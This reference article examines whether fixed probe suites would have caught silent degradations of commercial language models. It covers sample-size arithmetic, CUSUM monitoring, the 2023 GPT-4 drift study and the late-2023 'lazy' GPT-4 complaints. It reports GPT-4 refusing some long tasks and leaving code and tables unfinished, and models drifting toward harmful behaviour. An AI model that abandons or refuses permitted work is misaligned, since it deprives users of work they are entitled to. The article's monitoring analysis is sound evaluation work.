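# Would fixed probe suites have caught the known silent degradations of commercial language models?

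## What a fixed probe suite is, and what it takes to catch a degradation

A fixed probe suite is a set of prompts sent repeatedly to a deployed language model, with the answers scored by the same rule each time. If the model's behaviour changes, the scores should change too. The method exists because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their commercial models on their own servers, where customers cannot inspect them. Some of these models have had silent degradations, meaning they got worse and the provider did not say so when the problem began. Without earlier scores, a user who suspects a silent degradation has little to go on besides memory. The best-known episodes are the complaints of late 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become lazy, the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, and three infrastructure bugs in Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025.

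### How a model changes while its name stays the same

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its response to a prompt. Some of the model names that customers use are only pointers, so a provider can swap one set of weights for another without changing the name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four updates to the model behind the name chat-latest between June and November 2026, and none of the four entries describes how the behaviour differs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a case where the difference was large. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same name in OpenAI's API (the interface that customers' programs use to reach the model), and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

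In a 2023 post quoted by a contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI acknowledged that a new model version may do worse on some tasks, and gave this as its reason for letting customers pin a version. A pinned version is a snapshot, which is a model version that the provider says it keeps unchanged, usually with a date in its name.

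Pinning removes only one cause of change. In an older list of its models, Anthropic told developers that snapshots with the same date were identical on all platforms and did not change. Anthropic now says in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model's name stay fixed, but the serving infrastructure around them can change. That infrastructure includes the router that sends each request to a machine, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the software that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic advises customers who notice odd behaviour in a stable model to suspect an infrastructure update first. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other possible causes, including quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and distillation (replacing a model with one trained to imitate it).

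A fault in the serving software can affect only some kinds of input. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

Providers can also change the system prompt, the text they place in front of every conversation. Anthropic revises the prompt in its chat apps from time to time, and the revisions do not apply to its API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The company publishes one version of the current prompt, but not the versions used in chats with web search turned on. Product defaults also change. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI switched its Agents API to compacting long conversations in the background unless the customer opts out.

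A suite can reach a model through different surfaces, such as the chat app, the provider's API, a cloud reseller or a coding tool. These surfaces may all use the same model name, but they can differ in their harness, the surrounding software that includes the system prompt, tools and memory handling. A suite that probes only one surface can therefore miss a fault that exists on another.

### Probes, scorers and baselines

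A probe is a fixed prompt, or a short scripted exchange, and a rule for scoring the answer. For example, the prompt might be a request for a function that sorts dates, and the answer passes if the function handles twenty test inputs correctly. Sending a probe once and scoring the answer is a run, and the pass rate is the share of runs that pass.

A probe suite's ability to catch a degradation also depends on the settings it runs with. Kaplan trained versions of a small open model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and asked each version the same questions. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they changed steadily as the share grew. A suite run only with reasoning on would have missed the damage in most of those versions.

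The scorer is the program, person or model that turns an answer into a score. Kaplan argues that an imperfect scorer is usable because its errors cancel when it rates the answers from both before and after a change, unless the change is entirely of a kind it can't detect. That is right about false differences, but the errors still shrink real ones. If a scorer misjudges one in ten correct answers and one in ten incorrect ones, a true fall in the pass rate from 80% to 75% shows up as a fall from 74% to 70%. And if the scorer is itself a commercial model, its provider can change it silently, and the scores will move even though the probed model hasn't changed.

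The baseline is the set of earlier scores against which new ones are compared. It can be fixed, such as the first month of the suite, or rolling, such as the previous four weeks. Slow drift is easier to see against a fixed baseline. If a model's pass rate starts at 80% and falls by half a point a week, after twenty weeks it is 70%, ten points below a fixed baseline. The average of the previous four weeks is 71.25%, so the gap from a rolling baseline is only 1.25 points, the same as it has been every week since the fourth. A rolling baseline does reveal a sudden drop, but only for four weeks, because after that it consists entirely of scores from after the drop.

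A rolling baseline suits a search for sudden jumps. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a monitoring project that queried commercial models every hour, compared each reading with a running average over 100 samples, or about four days. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when deployed agents learn or face inputs that adapt to them. This is less of a concern for a fixed probe suite, because its inputs never change. A fixed baseline must be measured while the model is working properly, and measured again whenever the provider announces a new version.

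### Five conditions, and a guard against hindsight

A suite catches a silent degradation only if all of the following hold.

1. The fault reaches the surface that the suite probes.
2. Some prompt in the suite elicits it.
3. The scorer records it as a worse answer.
4. The runs suffice to tell the change from noise.
5. The alarm comes early enough to matter.

These conditions are this reference's own, not an established standard. The last one is measured by lead time, meaning how much earlier the alarm would have come than users' complaints or the provider's own discovery.

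The image bug of September 2026 is a small test case. OpenAI wrote that the fix improved results both in the API and in Codex, its coding tool, so probes sent through the API would have reached the fault. Text prompts would not have triggered it, but screenshots or pictures of tables might have, with a program checking each answer against the known contents. OpenAI did not say how far accuracy fell, so the number of runs needed to detect the bug is unknown. The biggest problem is timing, because both models had entered the API on 22 September, which left about three days to detect the bug before it was fixed. If the bug was present from launch, there was no healthy baseline to compare against.

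Almost anyone can write a probe for a fault once its cause is public, so this report sorts probes into three classes to keep that knowledge from deciding the verdicts. An existing probe, such as a question from a public benchmark, was already published or in use when the fault began. A foreseeable probe did not exist yet, but a careful designer could have written it from what was public at the time. A hindsight probe is one a designer would think of only after reading the postmortem, the provider's later account of the cause. In the trial case, image questions count as existing probes because public tests of image understanding were already years old when the fault began.

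Telling foreseeable probes from hindsight ones takes judgment. A reasonable check is whether a designer could have justified the probe to a colleague without mentioning the fault. A probe chosen because its results shifted will look more sensitive than it is, and Kaplan took a related precaution. A preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour had shown the clearest shifts in two of them, so he wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions.

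### How many runs a comparison needs

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next even if nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. A suite therefore needs enough runs to distinguish a real decline from this noise.

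The standard formula for comparing two pass rates, which the consultancy Select Statistics uses in its online calculator, is

n = (z for the error level + z for the power)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

Here n is the number of runs in each period, p0 is the baseline pass rate, and p1 is the pass rate after the change. The error level is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and power is the chance of an alarm when the pass rate has moved from p0 to p1. The two z values are the distances on the bell curve that correspond to these chances. They are 1.96 for a 5% error level, counting changes in either direction, and 0.84 for 80% power. The p(1 − p) terms measure how much single runs vary.

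For a fall from 80% to 75%, the first factor is 2.8², or 7.84, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, and the squared difference is 0.0025. Detecting this fall therefore takes about 1,090 runs in each period. Bigger falls take far fewer runs to detect. The table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, which uses a slightly different formula, gives 295 runs for a fall from 80% to 70% and 40 for a fall from 80% to 50%.

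Suppose instead that the fault affects only a tenth of requests, lowering their pass rate from 80% to 75% as before. The overall pass rate then falls to 79.5%, and the formula gives about 101,000 runs per period. If a fault affects a share f of requests and lowers their pass rate by d, the overall pass rate falls by f × d. The formula divides by the square of that fall, so a tenth of the share requires roughly a hundred times as many runs. The exact factor here is 93, because single runs vary a little less at a pass rate of 79.5% than at 75%. If the fault affects one request in a hundred, the formula gives about ten million runs per period.

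This arithmetic assumes that the fault affects each request independently. If a router assigns whole accounts to a faulty machine, a suite run from a single account will hit the fault in nearly every run or in none. Adding accounts would then improve the chance of catching the fault, but repeating the suite from the same account would not.

Dilution can also happen inside the suite. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across all seven behaviours did not change, but the scores for individual behaviours did. If a suite has ten equal groups of probes and a fault lowers one group from 80% to 75%, the overall score again falls by half a point, and the overall comparison again takes 101,000 runs. Testing each group separately, at a tenth of the error level to allow for ten tests, takes about 1,850 runs per group, or 18,500 in all. A designer who suspects that faults will be narrow should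 report scores by group.

Two choices made earlier also change the number of runs the formula requires. The scorer that misjudges one answer in ten raises it from 1,090 to about 1,970. For the model that drifted to 70% over twenty weeks, detecting the decline takes about 290 runs per period with the fixed baseline and about 21,000 with the rolling baseline.

Whether so many runs are affordable depends on the probe. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A short question with 500 tokens each way costs 0.6 cents, so 1,090 runs cost about $7 and 101,000 about $600. A coding task that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs 40 cents at the uncached rate, so 1,090 runs cost roughly $440 and 101,000 roughly $40,000. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*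 (2026) says that because of this expense, few projects that rerun ability tests over time can cover many models and providers.

### Faults that a healthy model almost never shows

Some failures, such as an answer made of random characters, almost never occur in a healthy model, so seeing even one is strong evidence of a degradation. If a fault appears at rate r, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. For a fault that spoils one answer in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

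This method needs far fewer runs than comparing pass rates. If a fault affects a tenth of requests and turns 5% of those answers into random characters, it spoils 0.5% of all answers. That is the same overall loss as in the 101,000-run example, but 3/r gives 600 runs. If the affected share were ten times smaller, this method would need ten times as many runs, while comparing pass rates would need a hundred times as many.

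This advantage depends on the healthy rate being close to zero, and the scorer's rate of false flags must be close to zero too. If the scorer wrongly flags one sound answer in 200, false sightings are as frequent as true ones in this example, and the advantage is gone. A short clean record doesn't establish a near-zero rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for doctors and surgeons, applies the same rule in reverse to operations without complications. A series without a given complication only sets an upper limit on that complication's rate. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Treating a one-in-a-thousand event as an alarm therefore requires a baseline of about 3,000 clean runs.

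### Testing every day

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for one test, but a monitor runs many. Over thirty independent daily tests of an unchanged model, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Testing twenty probe groups separately every day would produce about thirty false alarms a month, and the people receiving them would soon stop reading them.

Daily tests against one shared baseline are not quite independent. If the baseline is two points too high by chance, every later day looks slightly worse, and false alarms cluster. A long baseline fixes this. When it is long enough that its own noise is negligible, each new period also needs only about 590 runs instead of 1,090.

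The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to use a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% threshold by thirty, for thirty daily tests, keeps the monthly chance of a false alarm near 5% and raises the number of runs required from 1,090 to about 2,200. Dividing it by 365 does the same for a year and requires about 3,000 runs. The number of runs grows slowly because the z values increase only slightly as the threshold gets stricter.

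A cumulative-sum chart, long used in factories and hospitals, keeps the evidence from earlier days that even a stricter threshold discards. The chart adds up the deviations of single outcomes from a fixed target, as *CUSUM* explains for medical procedures. With a target of 80%, each failure adds 0.8 to the sum and each pass subtracts 0.2. If the model's pass rate stays at 80%, the sum fluctuates around its starting point. If the rate falls to 75%, the sum rises by an average of 5 for every hundred runs, which soon becomes noticeable even though no single day looks alarming. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes detecting gradual shifts as the main use of the method.

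Someone must choose the threshold at which the sum triggers an alarm. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes this choice as a balance between the average number of observations until a false alarm, which should be large, and the average number until a true one, which should be small. In an example from the software firm SigmaXL's help pages, a cumulative-sum chart with a false alarm about once in 370 points detects a shift of one standard deviation after 10 points on average. A chart that judges each point alone takes 44.

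These figures also apply to a probe suite. At 64 runs a day and a pass rate of 80%, the daily score has a standard deviation of five points, so a fall to 75% is a shift of one standard deviation. The cumulative chart would detect the fall after about ten days and the daily threshold after about six weeks, each with roughly one false alarm a year. Both delays assume a well-measured baseline. The cumulative chart also has to be tuned in advance. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, shows that a chart designed for a given shift detects that shift sooner than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms, while a chart tuned to small shifts reacts slowly to large ones.

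Another remedy is a monitor whose results can be checked at any time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes one built on e-values, which are running scores whose expected value stays at or below one as long as nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often it is checked.

An alarm from any of these methods shows that the scores have changed, but not why. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* tracked births in which the baby scored low on the Apgar test of newborn health. The chart signalled a real rise, with 27 cases in a year, ten more than expected. The paper still advises starting every investigation by checking the data. For a probe suite, that means ruling out a changed scorer, a failed connection or an altered setting before blaming the provider.

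### Why repeating the same prompts reduces the noise

The sample sizes so far are somewhat larger than a fixed suite needs. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a run's score when each run uses a new prompt drawn at random. Scores then vary because prompts differ in difficulty and because the model's answers to the same prompt differ in quality. A fixed suite repeats the same prompts, so only the variation in the answers remains.

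*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variance due to differences between questions from the variance due to randomness in the answers. In its example, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, and the average pass rate is 50%. The variance per question in a single run is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the answers. When the same questions are repeated, only the 1/6 remains, which is a third less than the simple formula gives.

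The gain depends on how unequal the probes are. Suppose a suite runs ten probes equally often, and six always pass while four pass half the time. The pass rate is 80%, but the six steady probes contribute no noise, so the average variance is 0.10 instead of 0.16. If a fault lowers the four unsteady probes enough to bring the total to 75%, about 610 runs per period suffice to detect it instead of 1,090. Dropping the six steady probes would cut the need to about 240, but only hindsight would justify it, because nobody knew beforehand which probes the fault would affect. When a steady probe does start to fail, the suite can detect the fault with the fewest runs.

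Under Miller's formula for comparing two models, a test in which both models answer each of 198 questions ten times can detect a difference as small as 7.5 points 80% of the time. Most of the remaining noise arises because different questions are hard for each model. If a monitor tests only whether one model's scores on these same 198 prompts have changed, that source of noise drops out, and the smallest difference it can detect at the same rate falls to about 3.6 points.

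The reduced noise supports only a narrow conclusion about the suite's own prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts that the randomness of the answers is the only noise that matters to someone who cares about one specific set of questions, but warns that most evaluations aim to measure a general ability. A suite of fifty coding prompts can show beyond doubt that those prompts now fail more often. It is harder to tell how much worse the model has become at coding in general, because running each prompt a thousand times does not test it on any new coding problems. The usual error bars are often too narrow for such general claims. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

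Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that governs how randomly a model picks its words, to remove the remaining noise. On a true-or-false question, a model that would otherwise answer correctly 70% of the time is right every time at temperature zero. It is still right every time after a fault lowers the 70% to 60%, so the probe misses the change. If an API returns the model's probability for each possible answer, reading those probabilities avoids the problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, offers neither custom temperatures nor those probabilities.

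Noise can also be larger than any of these formulas predict, for instance when all of one day's runs pass through the same overloaded machine. Kaplan guards against this with a null test, in which he compares two independent samples from the same model and checks that the difference is zero. An outsider cannot be sure that a commercial model stayed the same between two samples, but can compare the days of the baseline period with one another. If those daily scores vary more than the formula predicts, it is safer to base the alarm threshold on the observed variation.

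## Mid-2023: the first fixed-prompt comparison of GPT-4 over time

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 by sending both the same prompts. It did the same with GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that some users took this as proof of their impression that GPT-4 had become less useful. The prompts had detected a real change, but the first scores were misleading.

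### An earlier study of simpler services

The same researchers had already used fixed inputs to test older machine-learning services, which classify an input instead of writing text. *How Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) found significant changes between 2020 and 2021 in 12 of 36 cases, each of which paired one commercial API with one dataset. The preprint, *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), reports that accuracy rose in some of those 12 cases and fell in others, always by more than one percentage point. Most differences were between one and three points, but Google's speech recognition changed by more than 20 points on one set of spoken digits.

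IBM's speech recognition lost seven points on another set of digits, partly because it mistook "four" for "five" more often. Chen and colleagues therefore recommended comparing not only overall accuracy but also confusion matrices, which are tables showing how often a model gave each possible answer for each correct answer. They could not complete such a table from their first test of GPT-4 on prime numbers, because every question had the same correct answer.

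### The tests and their first results

The first version of the GPT-4 study had four tasks: 500 questions about prime numbers, 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, 50 programming problems, and visual puzzles written as grids of numbers. Chen and colleagues sent the prompts through OpenAI's API at a temperature of 0.1.

Each prime question asked whether a number, such as 17077, was prime. The prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]", and the scorer compared that final answer with the correct one. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, while GPT-4's fell.

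Chen and colleagues used the 50 latest "easy" programming problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the solutions in training. They told the models to return only the code. They then sent each complete answer to LeetCode's automatic judge and counted it as "directly executable" if the judge accepted it. The share of directly executable answers fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5.

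These changes are too large to be noise. About 15 problems per snapshot are enough to detect a fall from 52% to 10%, by the standard sample-size formula. For the primes, an exact test at the 5% significance level would have detected the change about 82% of the time with only four questions per snapshot.

A later version of the study also measured how often two runs of the same snapshot gave different answers. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, two runs of GPT-3.5 differed on 2.8% of answers for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of the answers changed. Kaplan describes the repeated runs as the closest published counterpart of his null test, but notes that the study does not state how small a change its measurements could detect.

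### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that neither the prime test nor the coding test showed a loss of ability. They distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and happens only once per model. Companies then regularly fine-tune the model, a cheaper form of training that strongly affects its behaviour. An updated model can therefore behave very differently while its capabilities stay largely the same.

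Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to the prime test was that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers yes scores 100% on such a test without calculating anything, and one that always answers no scores 0%. They therefore tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so the models could not take a shortcut such as checking the last digit.

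The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that these numbers were prime too, while the June version almost always answered that they were composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only their default answers had changed. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that fine-tuning after March might have exposed GPT-4 to fewer primes and more composites.

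Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned whether the models were doing the calculations at all. In one answer, the March version of GPT-4 listed every possible prime divisor of 19997 and then wrote that none of them worked, without dividing by any. But in another response to the same question, which Chen and colleagues later published, GPT-4 wrote out the result of each division. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the line between carrying out the method and pretending to is unclear.

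In the coding test, the problem was that the June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code. These marks make a chat window display the text as code, but they are not valid Python, so LeetCode's judge rejected the answers. The judge also tests whether code gives the right results, so Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to write that the study had only checked whether the code could run. But they were right that the formatting lowered the model's score.

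### The revised study

Chen and colleagues later published a revised version that added four tasks and changed both disputed tests. For code, they added a second score, calculated after removing any non-code text. On this score, GPT-4 improved from 52% in March to 70% in June, while GPT-3.5 barely changed, from 46% to 48%. GPT-4's 18-point rise may not reflect its coding ability in general, because the study used only 50 problems per snapshot. By the sample-size formula, reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 110.

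The revised version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" added 500 composites to the prime test, drawn at random from the same range as the primes. It reported that the June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, and cited Narayanan and Kapoor for similar findings. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. One of the paper's tables conflicts with these figures, giving 49.6% for GPT-4 in June and 56.8% for GPT-3.5 in March.

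The two teams reached different results because they used different composites. Most of the randomly drawn composites were easy, since more than half of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even and only about 5% have no factor below 30. If the March version again scored 97.6% on the primes, it must have recognised 70.4% of these composites to reach 84.0% overall. It could recognise many easy composites, such as 9175, which is divisible by 5, but not the hard ones that Narayanan and Kapoor chose. The June version answered "composite" about 99% of the time, almost regardless of the number, so GPT-4 did become less accurate on the test with randomly drawn composites.

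The June version probably scored lower because it had stopped working through the problem. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, although the prompt still told it to think step by step. When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 50.5%.

Another task in the revised study, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval, shows this more clearly. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, so GPT-4 had not become worse at answering immediately. It no longer followed an instruction that had helped it a great deal in March.

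This was a loss of ability only if no other prompt could have made the June version write out its reasoning again. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in a talk that October that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability, but their original critique does not report testing any. They accepted that the distinction may matter little to customers, whose software can break in either case.

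### How the choice of probes and scorer changes the result

GPT-4's apparent change between March and June 2023 depends heavily on which prompts and scoring rule are used:

| Prompts and scoring | March | June | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | Almost total loss |
| 500 primes and 500 random composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | Large loss |
| 500 primes and 500 composites with no factor below 30 | about 50% | about 50% | None |
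| 50 coding problems, complete answer | 52% | 10% | Large loss |
| 50 coding problems, formatting removed | 52% | 70% | Gain |

The third row is an estimate based on Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that each version gave nearly the same answer every time. It also shows that a suite with equal numbers of primes and composites can miss a change completely if it only tracks overall accuracy. If a model always answers "prime" in March and always answers "composite" in June, its accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on the primes and rises from 0% to 100% on the composites, but its overall accuracy stays at 50%.

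Reporting the two groups separately solves this problem and also helps distinguish a new default answer from a loss of accuracy. If a model's answers don't depend on the number it is given, its pass rates on the two groups add up to 100%, whatever its default answer is. With the random composites, GPT-4's pass rates added up to 168% in March and about 102% in June. A suite with this design would have shown that GPT-4 had switched its default answer and lost nearly all of its ability to tell the two groups apart under that prompt. If the composites had all been the harder ones, the sum would have been close to 100% both times, and the suite would have shown only the switch.

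Removing the formatting from code has a drawback too. A suite that did so before every test would have recorded an improvement in June, while customers whose programs ran GPT-4's answers directly were getting errors. The extra marks also violated the prompt, which had asked for code only. Scoring each answer both with and without the formatting is better. From the June scores of 10% with the marks and 70% without them, a customer could have seen that most of the code still worked and that removing the marks would fix the problem.

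Formatting can also make an older model look worse than it was. In one of the added tasks, GPT-4 answered questions by searching Wikipedia through LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. Its score rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for the later one, partly because some of the March version's answers, including at least one correct answer, did not follow the required format and LangChain could not read them.

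For other tasks, a designer has to decide which direction counts as worse. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion questions in March and 22.1% in June, which is a degradation for a researcher simulating a survey but perhaps not for someone who wants a neutral assistant. The share of sensitive questions it answered also fell, from 21% to 5%, and Chen and colleagues counted this as a gain in safety. Later statistical tests for change avoid this decision because they check only whether the outputs differ.

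Even when the scoring is clear, a small change in accuracy can hide a larger change in the answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. In *HAPI* (2022), a dataset that tracks older commercial services, a Microsoft service for recognising emotions in faces changed 3% of its predictions on one set of images with almost no change in accuracy.

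### Why this was not a test of catching a silent degradation

Chen and colleagues' prompts met most of the five conditions for catching a degradation. They reached the changed model, elicited the change, and produced lower scores, with far more runs than were needed to detect the drop. But the study could not test whether a probe suite would have raised an alarm early enough. Both snapshots had public dates and were available through the API at the same time, so the researchers knew there were two versions to compare and could still measure the baseline after the change. People looking for a silent degradation usually have neither advantage. Users had also been complaining about GPT-4 for a couple of months by the time the study appeared, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

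A designer could have chosen these probes without knowing of any fault. The primes came from an earlier paper on language models' errors, and a careful designer could easily have thought to include new coding exercises. A suite that sent the primes every day through a model name that OpenAI switched from the March snapshot to the June one would probably have detected the switch on the first day. But Chen and colleagues chose their tasks when both snapshots already existed, so their results do not show how often a suite designed in advance would include a task on which the model's answers changed so much.

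*ChatLog* (2023), Tu and colleagues' record of ChatGPT's answers during that year, came closer to real monitoring. ChatGPT's score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Tu and colleagues saw notable changes from March to April and from June to July, and inferred that OpenAI might have updated the model. They suggested that the March update had made ChatGPT lose some of its abilities. But their score, F1, measures how closely an answer's words match those of a reference answer. A correct answer loses points for extra words, so the score could also have fallen because ChatGPT's answers had become longer.

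## Late 2023: complaints that GPT-4 had become lazy

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 was leaving tasks unfinished. Code broke off or had comments such as "implement method here" in place of functions, tables ended after a few rows, and ChatGPT refused some long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported that users had been unhappy with GPT-4 for months, but that a growing number now complained of bad or incomplete answers, especially to requests for code.

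OpenAI (2023) replied on 8 December, through ChatGPT's account on X, that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". In a follow-up, which Search Engine Roundtable quoted, it added that it did not mean the model had "somehow changed itself" since that date. It said that differences in behaviour could be subtle, that responses to only some prompts might have become worse, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice. The period up to 11 November is therefore more important than the weeks after it.

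### Which model ChatGPT was running

Over the summer of 2023, OpenAI had moved GPT-4 from the March snapshot to the June one, whose knowledge ended in September 2021. On 6 November it launched GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper model with knowledge up to April 2023. ChatGPT would switch to the new model gradually, starting that day, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay* (2023). A Digital Trends reporter who tried GPT-4 in ChatGPT at the time found that it could already draw on events up to April 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo, assistants, and new API features* linked the launch to existing rumours that ChatGPT had a newer training date, so some accounts may have switched even earlier.

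ChatGPT's GPT-4 users thus almost certainly moved from the June snapshot to GPT-4 Turbo in early November. OpenAI did not explain in its post what it updated on 11 November. It may have finished the rollout that day or released a revised version of the new model.

On 6 November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) announced another change to the app: subscribers could now use web browsing, data analysis and image generation together instead of choosing between separate modes. A model with more tools usually needs a longer system prompt to describe them, so the harness probably changed in the same week as the model.

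API customers got GPT-4 Turbo only if they requested it by name, as gpt-4-1106-preview. A probe suite that kept sending prompts to the June snapshot would never have tested the new model.

### Four explanations and the scores each would produce

If the new model caused the laziness, a suite run through the app would have shown a sudden drop in early November. Scores from a single account would have dropped on the day OpenAI switched that account, while the average across many accounts would have fallen over several days. In the API, the June snapshot's scores would have stayed level, and GPT-4 Turbo would have scored lower from its first day. OpenAI's description of how it trains models makes this explanation plausible. According to The Decoder, the company wrote that separate training runs can produce models with different writing styles and refusal habits, even when the data are the same.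 OpenAI also wrote that it bases release decisions on whether the new model is better for real users overall, and a model can be better overall but worse on long tasks.

A changed system prompt would also have caused a sudden drop in the app, but the same probes sent to GPT-4 Turbo through the API would have scored as well as before. To tell a changed prompt from a changed model, a tester would have had to run the suite in the app, on the June snapshot and on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. The model would have been the likely cause if the app's scores had moved from the June snapshot's level to GPT-4 Turbo's, and the system prompt would have been the most likely cause if they had fallen well below both.

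The third possibility is that users were slow to notice weaknesses that had been there for some time. Scores would then have stayed level while the complaints grew. OpenAI's statement implies that scores stayed level from 11 November onwards, which a suite could have checked. If the model had passed 80% of 1,090 runs in mid-November and 80% of another 1,090 in early December, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 3.4 percentage points, and the suite would have ruled out any larger fall on its own prompts. That would have been useful to users who suspected OpenAI of making further changes in secret.

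A flat line is good evidence against the complaints only if the probes can detect laziness. Scores on fifty short history questions would have stayed level through November no matter how many functions GPT-4 left out of its code. A tester can check a suite by deliberately causing the fault, for example by adding an instruction to abbreviate long sections. If the score doesn't fall, the suite cannot measure laziness. The suite must also have started before the model changed. One that began on 12 November would have had no scores from the old model, so its line would have been flat even if the new model was much lazier.

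The last explanation, known as the winter break hypothesis, was that the date itself made the model lazy. People do less work in December, so a model that had learned from their writing might do the same when its system prompt contained a December date. If so, the scores of a suite run through the app would have fallen in December and recovered later, while API scores would have stayed level unless the tester put the current date in the prompt. This explanation also fits the timing poorly. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, some users noticed ChatGPT refusing to complete tasks after Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November that year.

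### The winter break test

The developer Rob Lynch tested the hypothesis on GPT-4 Turbo through the API, and Willison (2023) reproduced his description of the test. Lynch used a single coding prompt, which asked for a machine-learning task without libraries, and two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December. He collected 477 completions with each system prompt. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. If the system prompts had made no difference, a gap this large would have turned up by chance less than once in four million tests (t-test, p < 0.00000023).

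Ars Technica reported that month that Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, had tried to reproduce the difference but found no statistically significant one. His result is hard to interpret without knowing the test's power. Going by Lynch's figures, the lengths of single completions had a standard deviation of about 630, so a replication with the same prompt would have needed about 140 completions per month to detect a difference of 212 four times out of five. With fewer, it could easily have missed a real effect.

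The p-value is so small that chance would be a poor explanation for Lynch's result even if other people had tried a thousand similar ideas and published nothing. But it applies only to these two system prompts and this one coding task, and the effect may not hold for other tasks. The test also didn't measure how much length varies between ordinary dates. If May and June differ by 200 as well, December isn't special. Running forty prompts once with each of the twelve months in the system prompt would have cost about half as much as Lynch's test and addressed both problems better.

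Even a confirmed effect would have explained little about the complaints. Lynch measured the length of answers, which is easy to count but doesn't show whether the model completed the task. Users were complaining about missing functions, and an answer can be 5% shorter just because it has fewer explanatory comments.

### Aider's refactoring benchmark

A more direct test came from Paul Gauthier, the developer of aider, a tool that lets a language model edit the files of a software project. On 21 December 2023, aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* introduced his benchmark for provoking and measuring lazy coding.

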